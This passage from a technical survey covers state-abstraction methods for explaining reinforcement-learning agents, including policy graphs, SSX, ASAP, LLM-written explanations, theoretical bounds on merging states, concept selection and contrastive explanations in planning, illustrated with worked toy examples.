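The choice also depends on the units of the reward. If each onion earned 10 points instead of 1, the value scores would be a hundred times larger, about 21 and 1.7. The two-cluster graph would then be chosen even with no size penalty, although the robot would behave the same way.

### What a CAPS user sees

The user's predicates come in only after the clustering. A predicate enters a node's label if it is true in more than a share β of the node's states. The user sorts the predicates into sets that exclude each other, such as "moving left" and "moving right", and CAPS joins members of the same set with "or". It joins other pairs with "and" if their correlation within the node exceeds a threshold δ, and with "or" if it doesn't. (The correlation is undefined for a predicate that is true in every state of the node, so a program has to treat that case separately.)

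Hayes and Shah's earlier method, by contrast, accepts a predicate only if it holds in every state in a group. It found no description for one group of Cartpole states, which CAPS labelled "Pole is standing up and cart is either moving left or right", plus a similar clause about the cart's position. The part about the cart's movement excludes almost nothing, so the label is less informative than its length suggests.

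The finished graph for Mountain Car is easier to read. In this task, a car in a valley is too weak to drive straight up the right-hand hill, so it has to gain momentum by rocking back and forth. The graph shows the car alternating between actions at the bottom. Once it is high on the left slope, it mostly stops accelerating and rolls towards the goal under gravity. The usual solution is to push in whichever direction the car is already moving, so the alternation at the bottom may come partly from merging states with different velocities.

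CAPS outlines a node in red if the policy's entropy there is among the lowest 10 percent, on the theory that an agent is most decided where the choice of action matters most. Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2023), in *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions*, use these critical nodes to answer "why not" questions. They force the agent to take a different action, let it continue with its usual policy, and report how many steps it needs and how likely it is to fail. A recording can't provide this evidence, but the method needs more data. The network that estimates the probability of failure needs about 100,000 samples, compared with 500 for the graph.

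Both papers measure fidelity, the share of steps on which the agent takes the action that the graph gives. Liu and colleagues simulated about 2,000 steps for each of five small tasks and averaged the results over ten graphs. CAPS did about as well as or better than two earlier graph methods, except in Cliffworld, where the agent walks along the edge of a cliff. The policy there is so regular that a method that nearly memorises it does better. The results appear only in bar charts, so the size of the differences is uncertain.

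A recording of 500 steps also misses things the agent rarely does. The Cartpole graph has no node for a fallen pole because the agent never dropped the pole during the recording.

### Splitting on features that change the value

*Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) introduced abstract policy graphs, the method that won in Cliffworld. The method requires a deterministic policy, its value function and a set of transitions between states described by yes-or-no features. Transitions from training can be used, because the algorithm discards any step on which the finished policy would act differently.

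The algorithm first puts all states with the same action into one group. Within each group, it then calculates the importance of every feature:

importance = (mean value where the feature is false − mean value where it is true) × √(p(1−p))

Here p is the share of the group's states in which the feature is true. The algorithm splits the group that has the feature with the largest absolute importance. It repeats this until every importance is at or below a threshold ε, so the threshold sets the number of groups.

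On the corridor, the first step gives three groups: Right, Left and Use. Within Use, the average value is 1.40 at the pot and 0.75 at the crate, so the feature "holds an onion" has an importance of 0.33. With ε at 0.2, the algorithm splits only Use, which gives the same four groups as the CAPS tree. With ε at 0.1, it also splits the journey to the pot into two halves, because the second half is closer to the reward. The robot takes the same action for the same purpose in both halves, so the extra node doesn't help a user who wants to know the robot's next action.

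The square root causes a more serious problem. It is never more than a half, and it is only about a tenth for a feature that is true in 1 percent of the states. Changing a feature can therefore change the expected value by more than ε even when every importance is below ε, which Topin and Veloso suggest should not happen. They set ε to the penalty for one step in their test task, so a group could mix states whose distances from the finish differ by nearly ten steps, if one kind is rare.

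The user sees a graph whose nodes show only a number and an action. Each node also has an exact list of feature values, and it contains exactly the recorded states with that action that match the list. The user can look up which features matter in a given state, and the agent's action should not depend on the others.

Topin and Veloso tested this on PrereqWorld, a manufacturing task in which some items have to be made before others. With 15 items there are 32,768 states. Given transitions from 10 percent of the non-terminal states, the method was right more than 93 percent of the time about whether a feature mattered, and this rose to 98.7 percent with transitions from 80 percent of them. Its predictions of the agent's actions several steps ahead were consistently correct when the task had no randomness. When the task had randomness, the predictions became steadily less accurate the further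 ahead they went.

The graphs also stayed small as the number of items increased. The number of states rose from 32 to more than a billion, but the number of nodes grew more slowly than the number of items. PrereqWorld suits the method unusually well, though, because all its features are yes-or-no facts that a person can understand. In a task with continuous speeds and positions, someone first has to choose the cut-off points.

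### Grouping by the routes between states

Grouping states by action or value can produce groups that are scattered across the map. In Four Rooms, an agent crosses an 11-by-11 grid with walls to reach a goal in the top right corner. A decision tree that groups the agent's positions by action mixes patches of "up" and "right" within every room, and a person looking at them would struggle to say where the agent is going.

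Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022), in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, instead group states that the policy connects. Their method, called SSX for Strategic State eXplanation, works as follows:

1. Calculate the probability of moving from each state to each other state in one step under the policy, and find the most likely path between every pair.
2. Give each state coordinates that place it near the states it is well connected to, using a standard technique called spectral clustering.
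3. Assign states to groups so as to minimise the sum of (distance from the group's centre)² − η C(s,G).
4. In each group, pick a few "strategic states" that serve as intermediate goals.

C(s,G) counts the most likely paths from group G to the outside that pass through s, so η controls how strongly the algorithm favors keeping a group's exits in that group. The algorithm selects strategic states with high counts and penalizes picking two that a likely path connects. In the experiments, it added strategic states as long as each one raised the objective by at least 10 percent. The researchers chose the number of groups based on what people could understand.

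In Four Rooms, the groups SSX finds match the rooms almost perfectly, and the strategic states are the doors. In each of the two rooms next to the goal room, the first door SSX picks leads directly to the goal room. SSX uses only information about which states the policy connects, so it doesn't need a map.

Of these algorithms, SSX comes closest to finding an agent's desires. The policy graph method requires the explainee to write down the region where a desire can be fulfilled, whereas SSX proposes such regions from the agent's behaviour. In a task with a locked door, its strategic states showed the agent looking for the key and then picking it up. When the door was unlocked, they showed the agent turning to face it and then going through. The explainee still has to work out the goals from the pictures.

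In larger tasks SSX can't compare all pairs of states, so it considers only those within six to eight moves of the current one. Its subgoals are therefore local, and an agent's real aim may lie beyond them. Luss and colleagues use a small version of Pacman to measure how much the main strategic state shifts when the settings change. Varying the limit between three and six moves shifted Pacman's position by 0.7 to 1.3 squares on average, and removing three pieces of food shifted it by 0.63. The ghost's position shifted further, by up to 2.6 squares, because the ghost moves at random. These results show that the subgoals are fairly stable, but the agent may not pursue them, and Luss and colleagues don't report how often the explanation predicts the agent's action.

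### Grouping by what the policy responds to

*ASAP* (attention-based state space abstraction for policy summarization; Bekkemoen and Langseth, 2023) groups states in which the policy depends on the same features. Bekkemoen and Langseth object to grouping states by action because it is circular to explain an action by a group that was formed using that action. They also object to grouping by value because people have no intuition for values, so they can't make sense of two groups that look alike and differ only in value.

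It trains two small networks together. One assigns each state s to one of k groups, and the other gives each group an attention map g, with a number from 0 to 1 for every feature. The map mixes the real state with a baseline, usually the state in which an episode starts:

masked state = g × s + (1 − g) × baseline

Training simultaneously minimises the difference between the policy's action probabilities in the real and masked states, the uncertainty about which group a state belongs to, and the sum of the attention values. The last term pushes the attention on a feature towards zero unless the policy depends on it.

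Bekkemoen and Langseth set the number of groups by hand after inspecting the results of several runs. They used five groups for the simplest tasks and eleven for Flappy Bird, in which a bird has to flap through gaps between pipes. The user sees an attention map and a typical state for each group, along with a graph of the transitions between groups. In one of the groups where the bird flaps, the map shows that the policy relies mainly on the lower edge of the next pipe.

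The main fidelity test replaced the policy with one that took the most common action in each group. The same number of groups was also formed from other information about the same policy. Scores are averages over 100 episodes, and higher is better.

| Groups formed from | Mountain Car | Cart Pole | Acrobot | Flappy Bird | Swimmer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| attention (ASAP) | −133 | 500 | −96 | 458 | 338 |
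| last hidden layer | −114 | 201 | −89 | 2 | 310 |
| the state itself | −200 | 44 | −500 | 2 | 51 |
| state values | −200 | 9 | −500 | 2 | 14 |
| *original policy* | −114 | 500 | −73 | 480 | 306 |

Groups based on values alone are useless for predicting actions, so CAPS and abstract policy graphs have good reason to include the action too. ASAP is the only method in the table that works in all five tasks. Grouping by the network's hidden layer, as Zahavy and colleagues did, is slightly better in two of them but fails completely in Flappy Bird, where the bird's survival depends on the timing of a flap. In Swimmer, the ASAP groups outperform the original policy, so they can't describe it exactly.

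The attention maps are easy to misread because they depend on the baseline. Suppose our corridor robot takes Use both in its starting state, at the crate with an empty hand, and later at the pot with an onion. Replacing all its features at the pot with their starting values wouldn't change the action, so the map could show zero attention to everything. This only means that the policy acts as it would in the baseline state, but a user might conclude that the robot ignores its surroundings. In fact, it takes Use because it is at the pot and holding an onion.

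ASAP also requires a policy with adjustable, differentiable action probabilities. It needs features that people can read, so it can't be applied directly to the pixels of a video game. Bekkemoen and Langseth add that the maps may not suit non-experts, who would need to know what each feature means.

### Training the agent to be easier to group

Unlike the methods above, which work with an existing agent, *ATA* (Abstract-Train-Abstract, 2025) trains the agent on abstract states from the beginning. It then clusters those abstract states so that every state in a cluster has the same action, and a user who has identified the cluster knows the action. The resulting policy graphs had up to 26.63 percent higher fidelity than the best earlier method, and the agents still earned competitive rewards.

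The design follows from a finding that larger clusters are associated with higher fidelity. This seems to contradict the assumption in CAPS that a graph becomes more accurate as its number of clusters grows, but both can be true. Small clusters fit the recorded states well, while a new state is more likely to be placed correctly if the clusters are large and each has a single action. Training on abstract states makes such clusters possible, because the policy can't react to differences that the abstraction removes.

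This kind of training can produce a weaker agent. *Learning on Abstract Domains* (2021), an earlier study of it, divided the states of four control tasks into fine, intermediate and coarse intervals. In Pendulum the agents did almost equally well with all three, but in Mountain Car and Cartpole finer intervals gave better results. The paper suggests starting with coarse intervals and refining them until the agent gets as much reward as one trained in the ordinary way.

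ATA also can't tell an investigator why an existing agent crashed a car, because the retrained agent might have acted differently. A company that has yet to build its agent could still use ATA to get one that is easier to explain.

### Letting a language model write the explanation

With all these methods, the user has to interpret a graph or a set of pictures. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, instead produce a written explanation for a single action. They first train a decision tree to imitate the agent. The tree applies a series of tests to the state, and all states with the same results reach the same leaf, so each leaf is an abstract state.

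A leaf's decision path is the list of questions and answers that leads to it. The researchers turn the path for the current state into text and give it to a language model, together with a description of the task and some examples, to get an explanation of the action. Suppose an agent in a search-and-rescue task moves east, and the questions on its path are only about which rooms are unexplored. The model can infer that the agent is exploring, since the agent is ignoring the rubble it can see.

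The method is meant to need only observed states and actions. However, its training procedure, DAgger, lets the tree act, collects the states it reaches, and adds the agent's choice of action in those states to the training data. This requires querying the agent during training, so the method can't be used for agents known only from recordings.

In the search-and-rescue task, an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims in a grid of 20 rooms. The researchers wrote the agents' rules, so they knew the right explanations. A "rescue" agent deals with rubble and victims as soon as it finds them, and a "search" agent explores every room first. A third kind of agent follows a fixed route and ignores everything else. A domain expert checked explanations by GPT-4, a model from 2023, in batches of 20. The table gives the share of explanations that identified the agent's strategy. For the first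 two agents, the states are ambiguous because searching and rescuing lead to the same action.

| Agent | Decision path | Examples of the agent's past steps | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rescue | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Search | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed route | 80% | 5% | 0% |

Without the decision path, GPT-4 assumed that an agent in a rescue task was trying to rescue people. Including the path corrected this assumption in most cases, but 10 to 20 percent of the explanations still missed the agent's strategy.

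The error rate is much higher for details. For a searching agent in an ambiguous state, the explanation named the wrong specific goal, such as the wrong room, 65 percent of the time. GPT-4 correctly predicted the next action from its own explanation 80 to 95 percent of the time in five of the six conditions for the rescue and search agents, but only 40 percent of the time when a rescue agent was about to reach its goal. The path contains only the rules behind the current action, so it often gives no information about what the agent will do once the goal is complete.

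Explanations based on decision paths also contained far fewer hallucinations, or invented facts, than those based on past steps or on no information about the agent. The remaining hallucinations are a concern because people didn't notice them. Zhang and colleagues asked 29 participants to mark false statements and found no significant relation between the marked statements and the false ones. Participants predicted the agent's next action better with explanations based on decision paths than with those based on past steps, but they didn't significantly prefer the decision-path explanations. A user's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that such an explanation is true.

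### What each method preserves

| Method | States in a group share | The user gets | Main fidelity result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAPS | similar features, actions and values | a graph with labels built from predicates | about equal to or better than two earlier methods in four of five tasks |
| Abstract policy graphs | the action and a similar value | a graph with a list of relevant features for each node | 93 to 98.7% correct on which features matter |
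| SSX | likely routes under the policy | pictures of states and subgoals | subgoals shift by about one square; no test of actions |
| ASAP | the features the policy responds to | attention maps, typical states and a graph | groups match the policy's score in Cart Pole and reach 95% of it in Flappy Bird |
| *ATA* | the action, in an agent trained on abstract states | a graph | up to 26.63% higher fidelity than the best earlier method |
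| Decision paths | the answers to the same questions | a written explanation of one action | strategy correct in 80 to 90% of the cases above |

We can't rank the methods by the last column because each figure measures something different. CAPS and ATA are better suited to users who want to predict the next action, and SSX to those who want to know where the agent is heading.

### Do learned groups mean anything to users?

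An algorithm may put the boundary between two groups at a velocity of 0.013, or at a value of −41, because the data divides there. Most users don't know what such a number means. The hand-made predicates in earlier sections avoid this problem, since a person chose every boundary for a reason that can be explained.

McCalmon and colleagues argue that an algorithm can group the states first and describe the groups with the user's predicates afterwards. Poorly chosen predicates then can't reduce the graph's fidelity. In McCalmon and colleagues' tests, the method of Zahavy and colleagues, which clusters on hand-made features, had lower fidelity.

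But this fidelity score assumes that the user knows which node the agent is in. The user has to work that out from the labels, and in the user study of CAPS about one person in five picked the wrong node. This can happen in the corridor even though the four-cluster graph predicts every action correctly. Suppose we label each node with the *hand* and *place* predicates that are true in more than 30 percent of its states. The robot is at the crate for only a quarter of its steps in the "onion, going Right" node, so the label leaves out the crate and becomes "holding an onion, between the crate and the pot". Something similar happens on the way back. As a result, 50 of the 240 steps match no label, and a user who relies on the labels can predict only 79 percent of the actions.

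Lowering the threshold to 20 percent solves the problem for this graph, but not for the one with two clusters. In that graph, the label for the "onion" node would include the crate and the space between it and the pot, but not the pot itself, where the robot spends only 17 percent of that node's steps. The "empty" label would likewise leave out the crate. Together, the two labels would omit exactly the 40 steps on which the robot takes the Use action.

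Labels can also overlap. If an algorithm splits the robot's journey to the pot into two halves, both include cells that count as "between", and a user cannot tell from any combination of these predicates which half the robot is in.

A designer can measure this loss of fidelity by assigning states to nodes using only the labels and recalculating fidelity. If fidelity is much lower than it was for the original groups, the users need a predicate that captures the missing distinction. If nobody can put that distinction into words, it may be better to merge the two nodes and accept a less accurate graph.

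## What theory guarantees about a grouping

Researchers have proved theorems about how much harm merging two nodes can do, mostly to help agents learn or plan faster with fewer states. The theorems measure harm as lost reward, so they apply to an explanation only if lost reward is what its user cares about.

### What merged states must share

Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Markov decision processes), sorted the existing rules for merging states into five kinds. Several of the rules use the action value Q*(s,a), which is the discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on.

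Suppose a delivery robot stands at one of five doors and can Ring or Leave. The discount factor is 0.9, and the job ends once the robot leaves or receives its payment.

| Door | Ring | Leave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| green | 0.9 at once | 0 |
| blue | 0.9 at once | 0 |
| slow | 1, one step later | 0 |
| guarded | 0.9 at once | −0.5 |
| poor | 0.2 at once | 0 |

Ringing at the slow door is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, the same as at the green door. Ring is the best action everywhere. From finest to coarsest, four of the rules allow these mergers:

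| Merged states must share | Doors that can join the green one |
| --- | --- |
| the reward of every action and its chance of leading to each group | blue |
| the value of every action | blue, slow |
| the best action and its value | blue, slow, guarded |
| only the best action | blue, slow, guarded, poor |

The fifth rule requires equal action values under every policy, not just the optimal one. Its coarseness falls between that of the rules in the first two rows, and in this example it also allows the slow door in the group. Any grouping that satisfies one rule also satisfies every coarser rule.

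Under the first three rows and the fifth rule, an optimal policy for the merged problem is still optimal when applied to the original states. Under the last row it may not be, because planning relies on values and the merged states can have very different ones. For example, merging the green and poor doors with equal weight gives a group that seems to be worth 0.55. A robot choosing between a job with an immediate reward of 0.4 and a one-step path to the poor door would take the path and receive 0.2.

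This failure matters less for an explanation, because a policy graph describes an agent that has already been trained. A surrogate built from the coarsest grouping would still ring at every door. Abel's dissertation, *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), accordingly lists this rule's loss as zero for the best policy the grouping can represent.

The information each rule discards does matter. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, give an example with four state variables: two coordinates X and Y, a colour number and a counter. Requiring all action values to match within a group keeps the colour and both coordinates. Requiring only the best action and its value to match drops the colour, and requiring only the best action to match keeps nothing but X. The colour can be dropped because it affects only the cost of changing the colour,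 which an optimal agent has no reason to do.

A user who asks "why didn't you change the colour?" needs to know how much value changing it would have lost. If we merge the guarded door with the green one, we can no longer tell the user that leaving would have reduced the value by 0.5 at one door and not at all at the other. Designers who expect "why not" questions should therefore keep states separate when their rejected actions have different values.

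### When merged states are only similar

Exact rules often merge very little. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, tried one on randomly generated problems with 100 states, and it merged none of them because no two had identical action values. They therefore allowed merged states to differ by up to ε in the value of any action, and proved that the resulting policy loses at most

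2ε / (1−γ)²

from any starting state, where γ is the discount factor. The proof has three steps:

1. Averaging over the merged states puts each action value in the merged problem within ε/(1−γ) of the true one.
2. The program may underrate the best action by that much and overrate another by the same amount, so a single choice can cost up to 2ε/(1−γ).
3. The agent can repeat such a mistake at every step. Adding up the discounted costs multiplies the total by another 1/(1−γ).

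The bound is very loose. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, no policy can earn more than 1/(1−0.9) = 10, so no policy can lose more than 10. The bound is 200ε, so it is informative only if ε is below 0.05, which is half a percent of the range of possible values. With γ = 0.99, that range grows to 100, and ε has to be below 0.005.

The bound is looser still if we merge states with similar rewards and transition probabilities, and it then grows with the number of original states. For the onion-carrying robot, with 10,010 states and γ = 0.9, the permitted difference in rewards and transition probabilities would have to be less than one in a million.

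Actual losses can be much smaller than the bound. Abel and colleagues tested the rule based on action values with γ = 0.95, where the bound is uninformative once ε reaches 0.025. In a ten-state chain, the agent lost nothing as ε increased and states merged. In a taxi task, the number of states fell without loss until ε reached about 0.025. Beyond that, the reward dropped sharply. The researchers attribute the drop to the merged states no longer containing what the taxi needed to finish its job.

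A better proof won't necessarily tighten the bound much. In *Performance Loss Bounds for Approximate Value Iteration with State Aggregation*, Van Roy (2006) studied a closely related method that groups states by value, and constructed problems where the loss comes arbitrarily close to a bound of nearly the same size. Van Roy also showed that weighting the states in each group by how often the resulting policy visits them can remove a factor of 1/(1−γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99, provided a solution with those weights exists.

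The loss also depends on how a program converts the policy for the groups back into actions in the original states. *On the relation of bisimulation, model irrelevance, and corresponding regret bounds* compares a simple way of doing this with a more careful one, and proves a strictly better guarantee for the careful one.

### Decision-Relevant Selection

These theorems apply to any grouping, including ones that nobody could describe. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) applies them to groupings built from predicates, which it calls "concepts". The designer supplies a bank of K concepts, and the Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS) algorithm picks k of them. States with the same values for all k concepts are merged.

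They illustrate the choice with four states arranged in a loop. The agent can go left, go right or stay, and it receives a reward of 1 for each step it begins in state 1 or 3. The bank has two concepts, "the number is even" and "the number is divisible by 3", and the agent may use only one.

With the first concept, the agent stays in odd states and moves out of even ones, which is optimal. With γ = 0.9, an odd state is worth 10 and an even one 9, so the average is 9.5. With the second concept, states 1, 2 and 4 look the same. The agent's best option is to keep moving in one direction until it reaches state 3, so it leaves state 1 even though staying would be better. Its average falls to 9.07.

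In this example, states 1 and 2 differ by 1.9 in the value of staying, so the bound on the loss is 2 × 1.9 / 0.01 = 380. The largest actual loss from any state is 0.9.

**The optimisation problem.** DRS starts from an ordinary trained policy π and its action values Q. The distance between two states is the largest difference in value for any action:

D(s,s') = max over a of |Q(s,a) − Q(s',a)|

Let x_j be 1 if the algorithm selects concept c_j and 0 otherwise, and let Y(s,s') be 1 if it counts two states as separated. DRS minimises the total distance between the states it fails to separate:

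Σ D(s,s') × (1 − Y(s,s'))

subject to four constraints, where square brackets stand for 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false:

- Σ x_j ≤ k, so it selects at most k concepts.
- Y(s,s') ≤ Σ x_j [c_j(s) ≠ c_j(s')], so two states count as separated only if a selected concept differs between them.
- Y(s,s') ≤ Y(t,t') whenever D(s,s') < D(t,t'), so a pair counts as separated only if every more distant pair does too.
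- Σ [π(s) ≠ π(s')] Y(s,s') ≥ ρ Σ [π(s) ≠ π(s')], so it separates at least a share ρ of the pairs in which the policy acts differently.

Finding the concepts that give the highest reward is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Raman and colleagues prove this by translating a known hard problem, choosing k sets that together cover the most valuable items, into this one. For each item they create two states that need opposite actions, and for each set they create a concept that separates the two states of every item in it. Choosing the best k concepts is then equivalent to choosing the best k sets. In practice, the agent visits few combinations of concepts. In the Atari game Pong, a bank of 228 concepts produced only 1,951 combinations in 200,000 steps, and DRS selected its concepts in under ten minutes.

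Abstraction error is the largest distance between any two merged states. When ρ = 0, a solution to the full problem makes this error as small as possible. This result depends on the third constraint, which the experiments omit because it is too strict and lowered the reward in one task. The tested version therefore minimises a total and may merge two very different states.

Under the robustness theorem, if every estimated action value is within δ of the true value, the abstraction error of the chosen concepts is at most 4δ above the best possible. The bound is 4δ because an error of δ in each value can change a distance by 2δ, once for the chosen concepts and once for the best ones. Even if some set of concepts had no abstraction error, the bound on lost reward would be informative at γ = 0.9 only if 4δ were below 0.05, so the estimates would have to be accurate to 0.0125 on a scale of 0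 to 10.

Mistakes in reading the concepts are harder to guard against. In the worst case, misreading a single state can merge the two states that differ most. If the mistakes are random, two states that differ on one concept still look different with probability p² + (1−p)², where p is the accuracy with which the program reads that concept. This probability is about 0.91 at 95 percent accuracy and about 0.75 at 85 percent. A second version, DRS-log, takes these probabilities into account.

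Raman and colleagues tested DRS on five tasks, using a quarter of each bank and six runs per method. They compared it with choosing concepts at random, choosing those that vary most, and a greedy search for those that best account for the action values. The table shows DRS's reward relative to the best alternative when the program reads every concept correctly.

| Task | DRS against the best alternative |
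| --- | --- |
| Cartpole | 159% better |
| Glucose (insulin doses for a simulated patient) | 44% better |
| MiniGrid (finding a key and a door) | 28% better |
| Boxing | 5% better |
| Pong | worse |

In MiniGrid, DRS selected three of the four concepts about the direction the agent was facing, while two of the other methods selected none. When neural networks extracted the concepts from images, one of the two versions of DRS was best or close to optimal in all four tasks.

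These gains are relative to other selections, and the agents could still score well below the maximum. In Cartpole, agents using three concepts, read with 95 percent accuracy, scored 77 out of 100, and agents using two concepts never scored more than 38.

DRS also helped when a person corrected a random half of the concepts while the agent was acting. The reward was then 87 percent higher than with the best alternative in MiniGrid, 40 percent higher in Cartpole, 4 percent higher in Pong and 0.5 percent higher in Boxing.

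All these experiments trained a new policy with the selected concepts as inputs, so DRS produces agents that are interpretable from the start and doesn't explain finished ones. The same optimisation needs only a finished agent's actions and action values, so a designer could also use it to choose predicates for a policy graph, but the published rewards don't show how good the resulting explanations would be.

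### Abstraction as compression

We can penalize detail instead of fixing the number of concepts. In 2019, Abel and several co-authors treated state abstraction as lossy compression, like saving a photograph as a smaller file, for apprenticeship learning, where an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) describes their method as adapting a standard algorithm from information theory to find the best trade-off.

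We can write the trade-off as minimising

I(S;Z) + β × (average loss of fidelity)

Here I(S;Z) is the number of bits that the group Z carries about the original state S. The loss of fidelity is the number of extra bits we need to describe the expert's action if we know only the group. A larger β makes fidelity more important. If the policy is deterministic and each state belongs to one group, the first term is the entropy of the group and the second is the action entropy H_a. The onion-carrying robot's 240-step recording gives these values:

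| Groups | Bits for the group | H_a |
| --- | --- | --- |
| everything together | 0 | 1.48 |
| by *hand* | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| one for each action | 1.48 | 0 |
| by *hand* and action | 1.65 | 0 |
| by *hand* and *place* | 2.33 | 0 |

For a deterministic policy, only two groupings can minimize this objective. The bits for the group plus H_a can't be less than the entropy of the action alone, 1.48 bits. Putting all states in one group minimizes the objective if β is below 1, and having one group for each action minimizes it if β is above 1. No value of β makes the six states built from *hand* and *place* the best grouping. Agents that act partly at random can have solutions in between.

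Grouping states by action reproduces the robot's behaviour perfectly but explains it poorly. It merges picking up an onion at the crate with dropping one into the pot, because both use the action Use. It is also circular in the way that Bekkemoen and Langseth object to.

Rosas replaces the demonstrations with a distance based on consequences:

d = difference in reward + γ × distance between the probabilities of what follows

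This keeps the two uses of Use apart, because one earns a reward of 1 and the other earns nothing. Rosas also proves that the error in the estimated values is at most

(learning error + abstraction error) / (1−γ)

The learning error measures how far the agent is from solving the merged problem, and the abstraction error measures how much the merging itself can reduce performance. Rosas recommends starting with a coarse grouping and refining it once the learning error has fallen to the size of the abstraction error. In small test problems, this gave nearly optimal rewards with heavily compressed states and actions. An observer with only a recording of an agent can't use the method directly, because computing the distance requires the rewards and transition probabilities.

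### A grouping can be safe for reward and still hide a mistake

Abel's dissertation names explainability among the properties it doesn't cover, and there are good reasons not to assume that the guarantees extend to it.

Suppose a warehouse robot receives one parcel at a time, each equally likely to have shiny or matt tape. Scanning a parcel earns 1 and skipping it earns 0, whatever the tape. The shiny and matt states have the same rewards and the same probabilities for the next parcel, so we can merge them under even the strictest of the five rules. The guaranteed loss is zero, because the best policy is to scan every parcel.

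But glare confuses the actual robot's camera, so it scans every matt parcel and skips every shiny one. In the merged graph, it scans with probability 0.5. A user would conclude that the robot skips parcels at random, and an engineer would have no reason to look at the tape.

*Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) proves that any policy defined on merged states must have the same action probabilities in all the original states that were merged together. The faulty policy therefore can't be expressed in this grouping.

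The surrogate test wouldn't reveal the problem either. A surrogate that scans half of the parcels at random earns as much as the robot, so ΔR is zero. Action entropy does reveal the problem, since it is 1 bit in the merged graph and 0 if we keep the tape. But if only one parcel in a hundred were shiny, the merged graph's action entropy would be just 0.08 bits, and we could mistake the fault for noise.

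Using the robot's own action values instead of the optimal ones doesn't separate the states either. With γ = 0.9, scanning is worth 5.5 and skipping 4.5 under the faulty policy, whichever tape the parcel has. The distance D in DRS is therefore zero, and only the constraint on pairs with different actions can keep the states apart. Raman and colleagues set ρ to 0.75, which in a larger task would let a quarter of such pairs stay merged.

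### The same best action for different purposes

Suppose a kitchen robot can reach both the onion crate and the pot without moving, and can either Use or Wait. Use picks up an onion if the robot's hand is empty; if it is already holding an onion, Use drops it into the pot and earns a reward of 1. Use is the best action in both states, so the coarsest rule merges them.

The resulting graph has one state and one action. It predicts every action correctly, and its surrogate earns exactly the same reward as the robot. However, the desire to put an onion in the pot is defined by the state "holding an onion" and the action Use, and the graph no longer has that state. A user who asks "why did you do that?" can therefore only be told that the robot always does it.

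Requiring equal action values would keep these two states apart, because with γ = 0.9 the action Use is worth 5.26 with an onion and 4.74 without. But stricter rules only separate goals that differ in reward. If the robot could also pick up tomatoes, and the pot gave the same reward for either ingredient, even the strictest rule would allow "holding an onion" and "holding a tomato" to be grouped together. A user could not then learn from the grouping which soup the robot was making.

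### Conditions that fit an explanation better

Some theorists start from a given policy instead of the optimal one. *Forward and Backward State Abstractions for Off-policy Evaluation* (2024) notes that most earlier work was about learning policies, and proposes separate conditions for using data collected under one policy to estimate how much reward another would earn. This task is closer to explaining a finished agent, but the conditions are still meant to preserve reward.

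For a policy graph with intentions, we can write down conditions that are sufficient. Merged states should have

- the same action probabilities under the agent's actual policy
- the same answer to whether they belong to the state region of each desire the user wants to test
- for each action the agent takes, the same probability of moving to each group.

The graph then gives the true probability that the agent will fulfil a desire within any given number of steps. With no steps left, this probability is zero in every state. If merged states have the same probability with n steps left, they also do with n + 1, because they have the same probabilities for the next action, for whether it fulfils the desire, and for the next group.

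The first condition separates the shiny and matt parcels, and the second separates the full and empty hands. The six-state grouping of the corridor violates the third and most demanding condition, because the cells merged as "between" differ in how likely the next move is to reach the pot. Keeping the exact cell satisfies all three conditions with ten states.

A designer can check for violations using only the recording, by splitting a group on a candidate predicate and comparing the action and transition frequencies in the two parts. If the frequencies differ by much more than their standard errors, the merger hides a difference in how the agent acts or how its surroundings respond. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, especially in groups with few visits, and the check can't detect distinctions that are missing from the recording.

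## Explanations in planning that match the user's model

A planner's model states what each action requires and what it changes, so unlike a recording, it covers actions the agent never takes. A policy graph groups states the same way for every question, whereas a planner can set the level of detail after a user asks a question, adding only the details that user needs to understand the answer.

### Dropping facts from a model

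In the simplest kind of planning, a state is the set of propositions that are true in it. A proposition plays the same role as a predicate in a discretiser. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which make some propositions true and others false. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to the goal. It is valid only if each action's preconditions hold in the state where the agent takes it.

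Suppose a robot with a low battery has to fetch a parcel from a locked storeroom. Its model has five actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take key | in hall | *has key* |
| Unlock | in hall, *has key* | *door unlocked* |
| Charge | in hall | *charged* |
| Enter | in hall, *door unlocked*, *charged* | in storeroom, no longer in hall |
| Lift | in storeroom, *charged* | holding parcel |

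At the start, only "in hall" is true. The robot's plan is Take key, Unlock, Charge, Enter, Lift.

We abstract this model by deleting some of its propositions wherever they occur. Every plan that worked in the full model still works, because deleting a precondition can't block an action. But some plans that would fail in reality now seem to work. Without *charged*, for instance, the robot appears to have no reason to visit the charger. *Using state abstractions to compute personalized contrastive explanations for AI agent behavior* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2021) uses such abstract models to represent users who know less about the task than the planner does.

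If a user might be unaware of any of the three propositions in italics, there are 2³ = 8 possible models, one for each subset of the propositions. These models form a lattice, a network in which each link adds or removes a single proposition. The full model, which keeps all three, is at the bottom, and the simplest, which keeps none, is at the top.

### From a foil to a missing fact

The user's question takes the form of a foil, the plan they expected instead. Here a user might ask, "Why don't you just go in and lift the parcel?" The method then works as follows:

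1. Find the models in the lattice where the foil reaches the goal. The user's own model must be one of them.
2. For each missing proposition, check whether restoring it would make the foil fail. It would if some action in the foil needs the proposition and no earlier action has made it true.
3. Choose the cheapest set of propositions that makes the foil fail. The cost is the number of changes to the user's model, which in this example means the preconditions and effects the user has to learn.
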